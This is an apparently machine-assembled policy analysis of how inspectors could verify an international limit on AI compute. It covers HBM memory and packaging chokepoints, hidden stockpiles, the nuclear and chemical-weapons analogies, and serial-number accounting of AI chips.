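AI Frontiers calculates that these stockpiles would be enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each, assuming no losses in packaging. With the 70 per cent yield that AI Frontiers applies to Chinese-made memory, the figure falls to about 1.1 million.

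Some buyers also found a gap in the rule, which covered bare stacks but not stacks already inside a chip. Several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors so that the buyer could remove it in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes the practice has stopped, because the companies' revenues have returned to normal. Inspectors under an agreement would have to follow the memory in every kind of package, including those whose logic dies are too weak to matter.

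The control does seem to have hurt Chinese AI chipmakers eventually. Nearly two years later, they could not get enough advanced memory to raise their output, and some were buying it through unofficial channels at several times the normal price, according to a Reuters report cited by Popa (2026) in *CXMT to start AI memory production*. Memory was scarce worldwide by then, so the control was not the only cause.

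This makes HBM a fairly good chokepoint, though some stacks get past it. It bears less directly on verification, because nobody had agreed to count the stacks and the buyers had strong reasons to hide them. Under an agreement, Samsung could give inspectors its sales records for those months, and China would have to declare what remained of the 13 million.

### Chinese memory and packaging

A compute agreement would also have to cover Chinese producers, which are further behind in memory than in packaging. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has sent samples of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, to several Chinese chip designers. In late October 2026, it expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20 to 30 per cent of its output worked, against about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the older HBM3.

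In February, AI Frontiers guessed that Chinese companies would make about 7 million units of HBM in 2026, mostly HBM3, enough for 600,000 H100-class AI chips. The October report makes that guess look optimistic, though the report is mainly about the newer type of HBM.

Low yields would also make inspection harder. If the quoted yields apply to whole stacks, a company with a 70 per cent yield has to start about 1.14 million stacks to ship 800,000, and inspectors must account for some 340,000 rejects. At 25 per cent, it has to start 3.2 million, and there are 2.4 million rejects. A company that was cheating might keep some of these and claim to have thrown them away.

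Packaging seems to have held China back less than memory has. Huawei already sells AI chips with eight memory stacks each, and Chinese chipmakers' complaint in 2026 was about memory. 华尔街见闻 describes JCET, a large Chinese packaging company, as working hard to catch up with TSMC and its rivals.

### Closeness, sites and burden

A finished package is closer to the activity an agreement would forbid than a logic die is. Someone still has to mount it on a board and supply power, cooling and a network, but server makers routinely do this within weeks. Inspectors at a packaging plant would get less warning than at a fab and more than at a data centre.

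Monthly stocktaking might be frequent enough. If each package in the example has the computing power of 2.5 H100s, the 2,000 packages in doubt would need about 580 days for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If the same thing happened unnoticed every month for a year, the 24,000 packages could finish the run in 48 days.

The number of sites is manageable. Three companies make most of the memory and about five do most of the packaging, each at several plants, and the Chinese companies add some more plants. Inspectors would probably have to cover a few dozen buildings, more than the handful of fabs that make most AI dies but fewer than the 96 large data-centre sites. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that with so few plants, governments could halt production altogether if tracking failed. They consider only whether this is technically feasible, not whether South Korea or Taiwan would accept it.

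On measurable output this stage does better than any other, because the packager tests every package and can give each one a number.

The burden on other industries depends on whether inspectors track the memory or the packaging. Packaging lines also serve products other than AI chips. Nvidia, for example, uses CoWoS for its Vera processors and its network switches. Because TSMC's lines are full of AI orders, makers of server processors have turned to similar processes at ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026). An inspector who treated every such package as an AI chip would soon miscount many server processors.

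Tracking the memory avoids most of this. Inspectors could concentrate on the lines that receive HBM and check the rest only occasionally. At the memory makers, they would do best to start counting at the finished stack, because HBM and ordinary DRAM share much of the same production and companies move capacity between them. SK Hynix moved some capacity back to ordinary memory in 2026, when its HBM4 ran late.

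### AI chips without HBM

Some AI chips use no HBM. Cerebras, an American company, makes a wafer-sized processor that keeps data on the wafer itself. Gaming graphics cards use a cheaper kind of memory and can train small models. But AI Frontiers found that every major maker of AI chips still relied on HBM in early 2026. Inspectors who counted only packages with HBM would therefore miss little of the capacity for the largest training runs. They would miss more of the capacity for running finished models, because designers have a wider choice of memory for that work. Inspecting only chips with HBM would also give designers a new reason to avoid it.

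An agreement could add other markers, such as transistor count. American rules presume that an advanced logic chip needs a licence unless someone trustworthy shows otherwise. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, a packager can do so by attesting that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For a package without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS thus treats the absence of HBM as some reassurance, but still limits the number of transistors.

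Counting transistors would bring chips from other industries back under inspection. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors, more than the H100's 80 billion. Chips without HBM are therefore a modest problem for a limit on the largest training runs, because inspectors could add products like Cerebras's by name, but they would be a serious problem for a low limit that also covered running models.

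### New packaging plants

An advanced packaging line is much easier to set up than a leading fab. It needs no EUV lithography, and Chen puts the wait for equipment at seven to nine months or more, while a new fab takes years to build. Several companies have entered the business quickly because TSMC cannot meet demand. A new standard, SPHBM4, may make packaging easier still. According to Tom's Hardware, it lets designers attach HBM through coarser connections over a longer distance, which removes the need for the costly interposer.

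Packaging alone therefore does badly on the test of being hard to duplicate in secret. Inspectors who watched only the declared packaging plants would be roughly where the IAEA was before 1991, with good accounts of the sites they knew about but little ability to detect undeclared ones.

The case for watching HBM is much stronger. CXMT earned 10 per cent of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and had customers desperate for its product, but most of its HBM3E still didn't work. A secret packaging plant would need both HBM stacks and dies, and the stacks would be hard to get if inspectors kept reliable accounts at the memory makers. This objection is a strong reason to extend the accounts back to the memory makers, but a weaker reason to reject the stage as a whole.

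### Parts put aside for later

Stockpiles are a harder problem, because a state could hide parts before accounting began and assemble them afterwards. HBM is very easy to hide, since the 13 million stacks that Chinese companies bought would take up about one cubic metre without their trays. A tenth of them would be enough for 162,500 packages. If each package performed as well as an H100, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 18 days.

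Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only when an agreement begins. For that to work here, the opening declaration would have to include loose stacks and dies as well as finished chips. Inspectors could compare the declaration with sellers' records, which set an upper limit on what a country might be holding. They would subtract the chips its companies had since sold.

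A hidden reserve also loses value as newer memory appears, and it is useless without a matching stock of logic dies. The Chinese shortage of 2026 suggests that companies had used up much of what they bought in 2024, since they probably wouldn't have paid several times the normal price if they still had large stocks. But a government's own reserve might have no visible effect on the market.

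## The view that no chip stage is comparable to enrichment

Several writers argue that no stage of the chip supply chain is comparable to enrichment. The arguments for watching data centres, fabs or memory all depend on there being such a stage. These writers' objections apply to every stage because they concern AI itself, which has many more uses than nuclear technology and, in their view, no input as scarce as enriched uranium.

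### An input that suppliers can withhold

Lauren Kahn of the Washington think tank CSET and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI has no equivalent to nuclear materials. Bombs and power stations both depend on a chain reaction, which requires special materials that few places can supply, so whoever controls the materials can decide who gets them. Computing power comes closest in AI, and they accept that TSMC, ASML and Nvidia dominate their parts of the supply chain. But smugglers have taken large numbers of Nvidia's advanced chips to China, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms can make up for weaker chips. The finished model is also software, and its owner often profits from distributing it.

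Kahn and Horowitz describe the non-proliferation regime, including the IAEA, as essentially an export cartel. A cartel fails if outsiders can get the goods elsewhere. Kahn and Horowitz would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely used technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

This argument is stronger against export controls than against inspection. If Chinese fabs caught up with TSMC, the United States would lose its leverage, but inspectors could still count the Chinese chips if China let them in. Smuggling is a problem for both approaches, since every smuggled chip is missing from someone's records.

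Belfield disputes that chips are harder to control. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, restricts equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses, and each item on its list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. Chipmaking is therefore more concentrated than the trade in nuclear equipment, but this does not show that chips are scarcer than enriched uranium. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) shares the doubts about chips as a permanent chokepoint but draws a milder conclusion, recommending several layers of control, including limits on training compute and checks on who uses leading models through the cloud.

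Kahn and Horowitz also argue that nuclear weapons are unusual because their value is binary. A state either has them or doesn't, and even an old, crude bomb changes how other states treat it. AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, which are useful even in crude forms and become more valuable as they improve. If so, there is no natural threshold for an agreement to set, and it is hard to say which stage of the chip supply chain is close to what the agreement prohibits.

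Enrichment is also a matter of degree, and the 20 per cent line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium is a convention, but it has a physical basis, because a device with too little uranium-235 won't explode. Nobody knows of an amount of training compute that separates harmless models from dangerous ones, so negotiators would have to choose a figure such as 10²⁶ operations largely by judgement. Kahn and Horowitz allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might have a binary effect, but they regard the idea as ambiguous and unproven. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to prevent superintelligence. Much of the dispute over thresholds comes from disagreement about whether superintelligence is a realistic prospect.

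### Civil use and military use

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, emphasises the line between civil and military use. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, and American nuclear cooperation with other countries relies on this. AI, however, has no peaceful "mode". A system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and one that writes a company's emails could also write disinformation.

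Their claim that neither bomb-grade enrichment nor reprocessing has a peaceful purpose is too strong. Some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium, and France makes reactor fuel from plutonium it has separated.

Klyman and Piliero also concede more about chips than Kahn and Horowitz do. They accept that leading models, like bombs, need finite physical inputs, and that governments could limit who builds them. But they consider it nearly impossible to prevent misuse once a model exists. They would therefore restrain behaviour, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which governed how their warships manoeuvred near one another and required advance notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Klyman and Piliero suggest similar notices for the start of large training runs. However, checking that nobody had skipped a notice would require knowing what the chips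 were doing.

In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, the essay most relevant to the choice of stage, thedavidsj argues that AI chips differ from uranium because they are themselves general-purpose. thedavidsj reports having had a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls. In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Electricity has countless uses, but inspectors can monitor the uranium without monitoring the people who use the electricity. Controlling AI chips tightly would mean intruding on the people and businesses that use them. It would also give whoever ran the controls enough power to make a permanent authoritarian government more likely.

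thedavidsj still supports some export controls and some identity checks on customers. Helen Toner raises a similar concern about authoritarian methods. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, prefers to use "adaptation buffers", the time before a new capability becomes widespread, to prepare defences against it.

### What the nuclear analogy is for

Researchers have long known about most of these differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover the early control of new technologies, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. The IAEA is a frequent model, but most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" also stress the model's limits, including the agency's trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software, the speed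 of AI development, the leading role of private companies, and the lack of any shared shock like Hiroshima.

Hatz replies that the analogy can be useful even if the similarity isn't close. Deterrence theory provides terms for describing rivalry over AI. Past failures also provide warnings. One such failure was the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of dangerous nuclear work that the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Because governments once took such plans seriously, ambitious plans for AI are easier to discuss.

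These uses give little support for applying the strategic-point rule to chips, because that means copying a procedure, and Hatz accepts that direct copying requires close similarity. The review also cannot show how many researchers accept the comparison, since Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory. One of the works it covers, by Hickey, suggests a useful test. Drawing on the INF Treaty, Hickey argues that verification depends on a technical way to tell permitted systems from restricted ones.

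### Uranium keeps a record

Enriched uranium passes Hickey's test even though enrichment is dual-use. A sample of the uranium shows its enrichment level, whatever the operator meant to make. The operator can falsify the records, but can't make 90 per cent enriched uranium test as 4 per cent without diluting it, which reverses the enrichment. Enrichment also leaves microscopic particles on surfaces in the plant, which inspectors can collect long afterwards to learn how highly the operator enriched the uranium.

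*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical traces to distinguish permitted computations from prohibited ones. Suppose two H100s have run for a month, one answering customers' questions and the other helping to train a prohibited model. Once the operator switches them off, their memory loses its contents and an inspector can't tell which one helped train the model.

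The H100 has internal counters that track operations, memory access and power. But engineers designed them for debugging, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers them the weakest basis for metering against a determined adversary, because firmware can access them. Someone would have to design a record for the chip, install it and protect it from the chip's owner, whereas uranium's record exists whether or not anyone wants it.

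Inspectors at fabs and packaging plants can therefore establish how many chips exist and, with later records, where the chips went, but not what they were used for. Whether that is enough depends on what the agreement forbids.

| Rule | What inspectors need to know | Is a count enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on yearly chip production | How many chips each plant made | Yes |
| Cap on a country's holdings | Opening stock, production, transfers and destruction | Yes |
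| Chips only at declared sites | Where each chip is | Yes, with checks at those sites |
| Limit on the size of a training run | How much computing went into one model | No |
| Serving users allowed, new training banned | Which kind of work each cluster did | No |
| Ban on certain AI research | The content of the work | No |

### Agreements that need only a count

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes an agreement of the simpler kind. Governments would set yearly quotas for high-performance AI chips and license the manufacturers. Chipmakers would log each batch of wafers, and international teams would help national regulators compare the log with factory output and shipments. The idea comes partly from the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs according to expected legitimate need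 and can enforce them without following every pill. The paper's examples of governments that might allocate chip quotas are the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, but not China. A cap without China would restrain only one side.

A cap also limits training indirectly, because a country can't complete a run for which it has too few chips. If an H100 works at 40 per cent of its peak, as in the earlier estimates, the largest number of chips that could not exceed a given limit in one year is

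limit ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷)

The second number in the brackets is the number of seconds in a year.

| Limit on one training run | Most H100-equivalents a country could hold |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | about 7,900 |
| 10²⁷ operations | about 79,000 |
| 10²⁸ operations | about 790,000 |

Enforcing even the loosest of these limits by counting chips would require the United States to hold fewer chips in total than SpaceX has at Colossus 2 alone. Most of the chips it gave up would have been doing ordinary work. This is the most damaging form of the dual-use objection, because an inspector who can't tell good uses from bad can enforce a limit only by restricting both.

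Nuclear power would face the same problem if nobody could measure enrichment. Inspectors would have to keep each country's enrichment capacity below 5,360 SWU a year, the amount needed to make one significant quantity from natural uranium. That is about a thousandth of the capacity of the plant that ships 1,000 tonnes of reactor fuel a year, and would meet roughly a twentieth of one large reactor's enrichment needs.

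The 2015 deal with Iran did include such a cap. It allowed 5,060 working IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz, with a combined capacity of about 4,000 SWU a year. Iran could accept this partly because it had only one power reactor, which ran on Russian fuel. A cap on dual-use machines is easiest to accept when the owner has little civil need for them, but the United States and China both have substantial civil need for AI chips.

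### Agreements that need to know the use

Article VII of the draft by Scher and colleagues shows what the harder kind of agreement would require. Members would accept continuous on-site verification of all chip use at declared clusters, and operators would declare their workloads. If the technical body decided its methods could not rule out prohibited work, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Inspectors would then keep checking that the chips stayed off, which they could do by looking, without having to determine how the chips were used. However, the owner would lose all legitimate use of the chips in the meantime.

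The article also proposes making a cluster bad at forbidden work. The technical body could limit how fast chips exchange data, how many operations they perform each second, or the numerical precision they use. Training usually needs much more communication between chips than serving users does, so slow connections might prevent training while still letting the cluster serve users. The nuclear equivalent would be a plant whose pipework couldn't produce highly enriched uranium. It is unclear how long such limits would work, since start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, according to Ansari.

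Ansari rated 20 hardware measures for readiness, and those that count chips were generally closer to ready than those that show how chips are used. Physical inspection and analysis of trade data are possible now, and chip registries need only ordinary engineering. Tamper-resistant meters on chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

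Outside measurements are available sooner but reveal less. Software that examines power use, network traffic and processor activity has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators trying to disguise their work. Recognising training is also not enough, because an agreement would permit some training and forbid the rest.

Some proponents therefore want to give chips the record they lack. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a secure device attached to each chip that could enforce agreed rules. It might, for example, detect risky biological data and block training on it outside controlled facilities. More speculatively, it might lock a chip used in a military drone. Such devices would address the dual-use objection by allowing ordinary work to continue. But thedavidsj spent months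 looking for a way to stop only the excessively risky uses while preserving other users' privacy, and concluded there probably wasn't one.

The two positions are partly compatible. A limit on training size requires only recording how much computing went into a run, which is a narrower task than judging whether the run's purpose is dangerous. Thedavidsj's objection would apply much more strongly to an agreement that banned particular research.

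Even *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which is very pessimistic about enforcement, sees some promise in compute. It rates how difficult cooperation problems are by taking the geometric mean of their scores on five conditions. Governing transformative AI scores 3,981 and nuclear rivalry 1,000, partly because the paper considers AI's harmful and harmless uses inseparable. If monitoring compute reduced AI's enforcement problem from "extreme" to "high", the same rating as for nuclear rivalry, the AI score would fall to about 2,500. The scores are rough judgements, so the direction of the change matters more than its size.

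A narrower problem is hardware outside the agreement. Scher and Thiergart warn that if developers learned to pool gaming graphics cards for large training runs, inspectors would have to check private homes or leave those cards unmonitored. They expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice any large attempt to do this.

### Who accepts inspection

The nuclear precedent is politically weak for the countries that matter most in AI, because the nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards voluntarily and on easier terms than other states.

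Under Article 1 of the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2018), Britain may, for national security reasons, remove a plant from its list of facilities at any time or withdraw nuclear material from safeguards. It must give the IAEA advance notice in both cases, but doesn't need permission. Inspectors look for undeclared withdrawals from civil use, since Britain is allowed to have nuclear weapons.

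According to the preamble, Britain volunteered in order to reassure other countries about their commercial position, which has little to do with restraining Britain.

A compute agreement on these terms would be nearly useless. The United States could remove Colossus 2 from the list, or China could remove Horinger, just before starting a forbidden training run. For an agreement to work, the leading powers would have to accept the kind of inspection they have urged on others at their own data centres and chip plants. The exception they would most want to keep is the one for national security.

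They have accepted intrusive inspection elsewhere, though usually by each other's inspectors. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution 47 per cent of the time. All ten clauses that barred interference with the parties' satellites and other national means of surveillance were in bilateral treaties. Missile treaties are therefore a closer precedent than the NPT for an agreement that began between Washington and Beijing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues nevertheless favour a new international inspectorate, because they have a treaty with many members in mind.

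### The chemical weapons model

Several proponents answer the dual-use objection by citing the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons* puts its membership at 193 countries. The United States, China and Russia are members and have the same basic duties as the others. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), governments modelled the OPCW on the IAEA, and the convention encourages peaceful chemistry while restricting chemicals that also have military uses.

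The Chemical Weapons Convention covers an industry much larger and more varied than nuclear power. It defines any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. It sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains substances with almost no use except as weapons or in making them, such as sarin, and a country may hold no more than a tonne of these in total. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient in some plastics. A plant must declare production of a Schedule 3 chemical above 30 tonnes a year, and can be inspected above 200 tonnes.

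A compute agreement could similarly grade clusters. The owner of a few hundred chips might have no duties, the owner of several thousand might file a yearly declaration, and the owner of a million might accept permanent monitoring. Al Ramiah and colleagues also see a parallel in the control of precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons. Officials who can't control every dangerous product can still monitor its inputs, and every large model requires compute.

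They add that the convention works even where harmful use is hard to distinguish from legitimate use. The distinction is hard to make for factories and precursors but much easier for the weapons themselves, because a laboratory can identify sarin in a sample. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas a single cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability was dangerous instead of whether a substance was present. The chemical regime is therefore a better guide than the nuclear one to dividing up a large civilian industry and treating great powers equally, but it doesn't provide the missing record of use.

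Judging capabilities would also require expensive staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. An agency that mainly counted chips would need far fewer of those engineers.

The OPCW's experience with powerful countries and their allies is less encouraging. Any member can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site in another member's territory. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that members don't request one when a great power backs the suspect. Syria, which Russia supported, used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and no member requested a challenge inspection there. For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government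 has to make the accusation. A mismatch between two chip counts could be a trigger with existing methods, but the parties would have to agree what a suspicious workload looks like and how to detect it before it could trigger an inspection.

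## Counting goods that are used but not used up

A mismatch between two chip counts can prompt an inspection only if somebody keeps the counts properly. The obvious model is the IAEA's accounting for uranium and plutonium. One objection to copying it is that reactors use up nuclear material, whereas running a chip does not use it up. Under paragraph 11 of the IAEA's INFCIRC/153, safeguards end when material is consumed, diluted or irrecoverable. A chip works as well after a training run as it did before, so its owner can start another run the same day or send the chip abroad.

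The objection is partly right. Uranium-235 that splits in a reactor is removed from the accounts, but the plutonium created there stays in them and would remain usable in a bomb for thousands of years, long after most chips have become scrap.

The bigger difference is that diverted chips can be used repeatedly. A state that diverts 8 kg of plutonium can make about one bomb with it, while a state that diverts a thousand chips can train one forbidden model after another until the chips fail. Chips are again more like centrifuges, which can keep enriching uranium after inspectors lose count of them, as inspectors did in Iran.

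Paragraph 13 also allows safeguards to end on material that a state wants to put into alloys or ceramics, in circumstances that the state and the agency agree on. There is no equivalent for chips, because a chip used to forecast the weather can later go back to training models.

### The balance for chips

Since using a chip doesn't change the stock, the accounts need no entry for use:

book stock = opening stock + chips made + chips received − chips shipped − chips verifiably destroyed

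Inspectors would subtract the chips they actually found from the book stock, and the remainder would correspond to material unaccounted for.

| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Kilograms, by element and isotope | Individual chips |
| Effect of use | Reactors consume some and create some | None |
| Ways off the books | Shipment, consumption, dilution, loss beyond recovery | Shipment, verified destruction |
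| Gap at an honest site | Within measurement error (zero for sealed items) | Zero |

Suppose a country starts the year with 1,000,000 chips, makes 100,000 and imports 250,000. It exports 50,000, and inspectors watch it destroy 40,000. The book stock at the end of the year is 1,260,000. If inspectors can find only 1,259,400, then 600 are missing.

The destruction entry is the easiest to abuse, because chips do break. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from a Washington think tank, estimated that about 5 per cent fail each year. The specification for Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, implied a rate of just under 1 per cent, but the estimate was set higher because graphics processors in an older supercomputer had failed about five times as often as their specification implied. That supercomputer's own rate was 28 per cent a year. These figures come from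 old hardware, and the rate for current chips could be quite different.

At a 5 per cent annual failure rate, a country with 1.1 million chips would have about 55,000 failures a year. If owners could write off failed chips without verification, they could report 55,000 working chips as broken and hide them. If these were H100s, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 53 days. This is why Scher and colleagues would keep broken chips in the records. Their draft also normally forbids salvaging the parts, and they suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them.

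In the example, inspectors saw 40,000 chips destroyed. If 55,000 failed, the other 15,000 should be in storage, and they belong in the count.

### What identity adds

Chips are much easier to account for than powders and liquids because each chip is a separate item that can carry its own number. At the plant described earlier, which separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent uncertainty in measuring yearly throughput would amount to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A gap of that size in the operator's accounts could come from measurement error alone or from the theft of enough plutonium for several bombs.

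Losses are harder to detect if the 1 per cent is a standard deviation, the usual statistical measure of spread. To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, inspectors would have to ignore any gap below about 1.64 standard deviations, or 132 kg. To have a 95 per cent chance of raising the alarm, the real loss would have to be twice that, about 263 kg or 33 significant quantities. Inspectors at such plants therefore also depend on seals, cameras and more frequent stocktaking. In 2005 the Sellafield plant in Britain had 29.6 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, nearly four significant quantities, which the government attributed to the accounts rather than to any real loss.

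No such error applies to 600 missing chips. Inspectors would know which 600 they were, who had made them and who had last reported having them. Checking serial numbers would also expose some tricks that counting alone would miss. If an owner lends chips to a neighbour on the day of the count, the neighbour's total may look right, but the serial numbers won't match the list. INFCIRC/153 requires states to have procedures for investigating differences between what a shipper and a receiver measure. With chips, the shipper and receiver could compare lists and find the exact item in dispute.

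Counting chips by serial number depends on the number being hard to fake. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that makers often burn the serial number into the chip, where an inspector can read it physically and electronically. Shavit considers making that number permanent a priority for chip designers, since an owner who could copy it could show inspectors the same number at two sites.

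A list of chips also has to include how powerful they are. Nuclear inspectors solved a similar problem with the effective kilogram, and AI analysts use the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it from the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100s. Scher and colleagues use 16-bit operations instead. The choice seldom matters much, but two governments could report the same chips in "H100-equivalents" and get different totals. An agreement would have to specify one method and require the number of chips to be reported as well.

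### Chips sold before the counting starts

The accounts would be much easier to keep for new chips than for those already in use. In July 2026 the New York Times, quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*, put the number of AI chips in data centres at about 20 million and said it should double roughly every nine months. The world stock's computing power had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Computing power has grown faster than the number of chips because newer chips are more powerful. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, puts the growth in computing power since 2022 at 3.3 times a year. If both trends held, the world had some 28 million AI chips by December 2026, with the computing power of more than 40 million H100s.

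Such totals are useful for describing an industry but far too rough for an opening balance. Both rest on estimates by Epoch AI, which works mainly from company revenues, prices and media reports. In most of its ranges, the high end is about twice the low end. The estimates cover chips from five large designers and still count those that have gone out of service. Even a 10% error in a total of 20 million would be two million chips.

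Establishing who has the chips is harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten take a total of 20.2 million from Epoch AI's data and match 15.7 million to a company. (They call these chips, though the figures may be H100-equivalents.) Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China, without a named owner, and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. An inspector who knows that Microsoft bought a chip still doesn't know which building it is in.

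Smuggled chips are part of the gap. In 2023 CNAS guessed that hundreds, or possibly a few thousand, controlled AI chips would reach China that year, and that a determined effort might bring in tens of thousands a year. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had already been smuggled into China. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* left smuggled chips out of its estimate of China's stock because they were too hard to quantify, and Epoch AI does not explicitly model them either. The top of Scher and colleagues' range is ten times the bottom, so their estimate gives negotiators little help in deciding whether a Chinese declaration is complete.

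But smuggled chips usually have records, even when nobody knows where they are. Nvidia made each chip, gave it a serial number and sold it. If inspectors had the makers' records, smuggled chips would appear as serial numbers for which no owner could produce a chip. Scher and colleagues propose collecting sales records for the previous few years from chipmakers, distributors and server companies. They argue that even secret government programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. This works less well for chips that a country makes for itself, since the government under inspection would hold the maker's records.

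Nuclear inspectors have had to reconstruct a past stock. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 after secretly building bombs, and the IAEA had to decide whether the country's opening declaration included all the highly enriched uranium it had made. Inspectors went through years of operating records from the enrichment plants. South Africa had by then decided to give up its bombs and wanted to convince the inspectors that it had. Inspectors under a compute agreement could not assume that every owner of AI chips would also want to convince them.

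The draft by Scher and colleagues gives countries 120 days to find every cluster with the power of more than 16 H100s, move it to a declared site if necessary, and submit a register. The register would list the type, number and location of the chips, with serial numbers where available. Countries would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving a chip. In a slower timetable in the paper's appendix, clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents would be registered on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by the tenth day and clusters of 100 by the hundredth, but clusters of 16 would not be reached until the second year. The slower timetable seems more realistic for the smallest clusters, but large owners could still register most of the world's computing power quite quickly, because so much of it is in a few places. The register resembles the hardware inventory that Krawec proposed,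 except that it would be mandatory.

### Five units in a hundred

If the opening register is incomplete, the unlocated share of computing capacity will shrink as monitored capacity grows, but the unlocated chips will still be able to do what they could before. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing capacity and inspectors can't locate 5 of them, which is about the proportion that Koopmanschap and Barten's figures suggest (a million out of 20 million). If all new chips were monitored and capacity kept growing at the recent rate, the total would reach 400 units in about 14 months, and the unlocated share would fall from 5 per cent to 1.25 per cent.

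If the agreement stops growth, even the share stays constant until chips wear out. After that, the share depends on whether owners may replace them. The last two rows below assume that 5 per cent of chips fail each year.

| Situation | Total capacity | Unlocated | Unlocated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the agreement | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| After 14 months of monitored growth | 400 | 5 | 1.25% |
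| Six years without growth, monitored chips replaced | 98.7 | 3.7 | 3.7% |
| Six years without growth, nothing replaced | 73.5 | 3.7 | 5% |

Some hidden chips might still work after six years, although Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of Nvidia's AI chips at between three and six years. That range describes a market in which owners can always buy something better, and many of them retire a working chip because a newer one does more with the same electricity. Someone with a secret stock and no legal way to add to it would probably run each chip until it failed, or keep some switched off as spares. Waiting would reduce the hidden stock, but perhaps more slowly than the usual lifespans suggest.

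The share matters for a limit that compares one party with another. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million, a ratio of 3.1 to 1. If the two agreed to keep that ratio and China hid another 230,000 chips, equal to 5 per cent of its declared stock, the true ratio would be just under 3 to 1. The United States would hardly notice the difference, which would shrink as both countries added monitored chips.

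The absolute amount matters when the goal is to limit what anyone may do. If those 230,000 chips were as fast as H100s, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in less than 13 days, however many chips the rest of the world had. China's chips are mostly slower, so the run would take longer. Scher and colleagues object to tracking only new chips because they think the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the total. CSIS made a similar argument about competition between the two countries, that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips for one leading laboratory.

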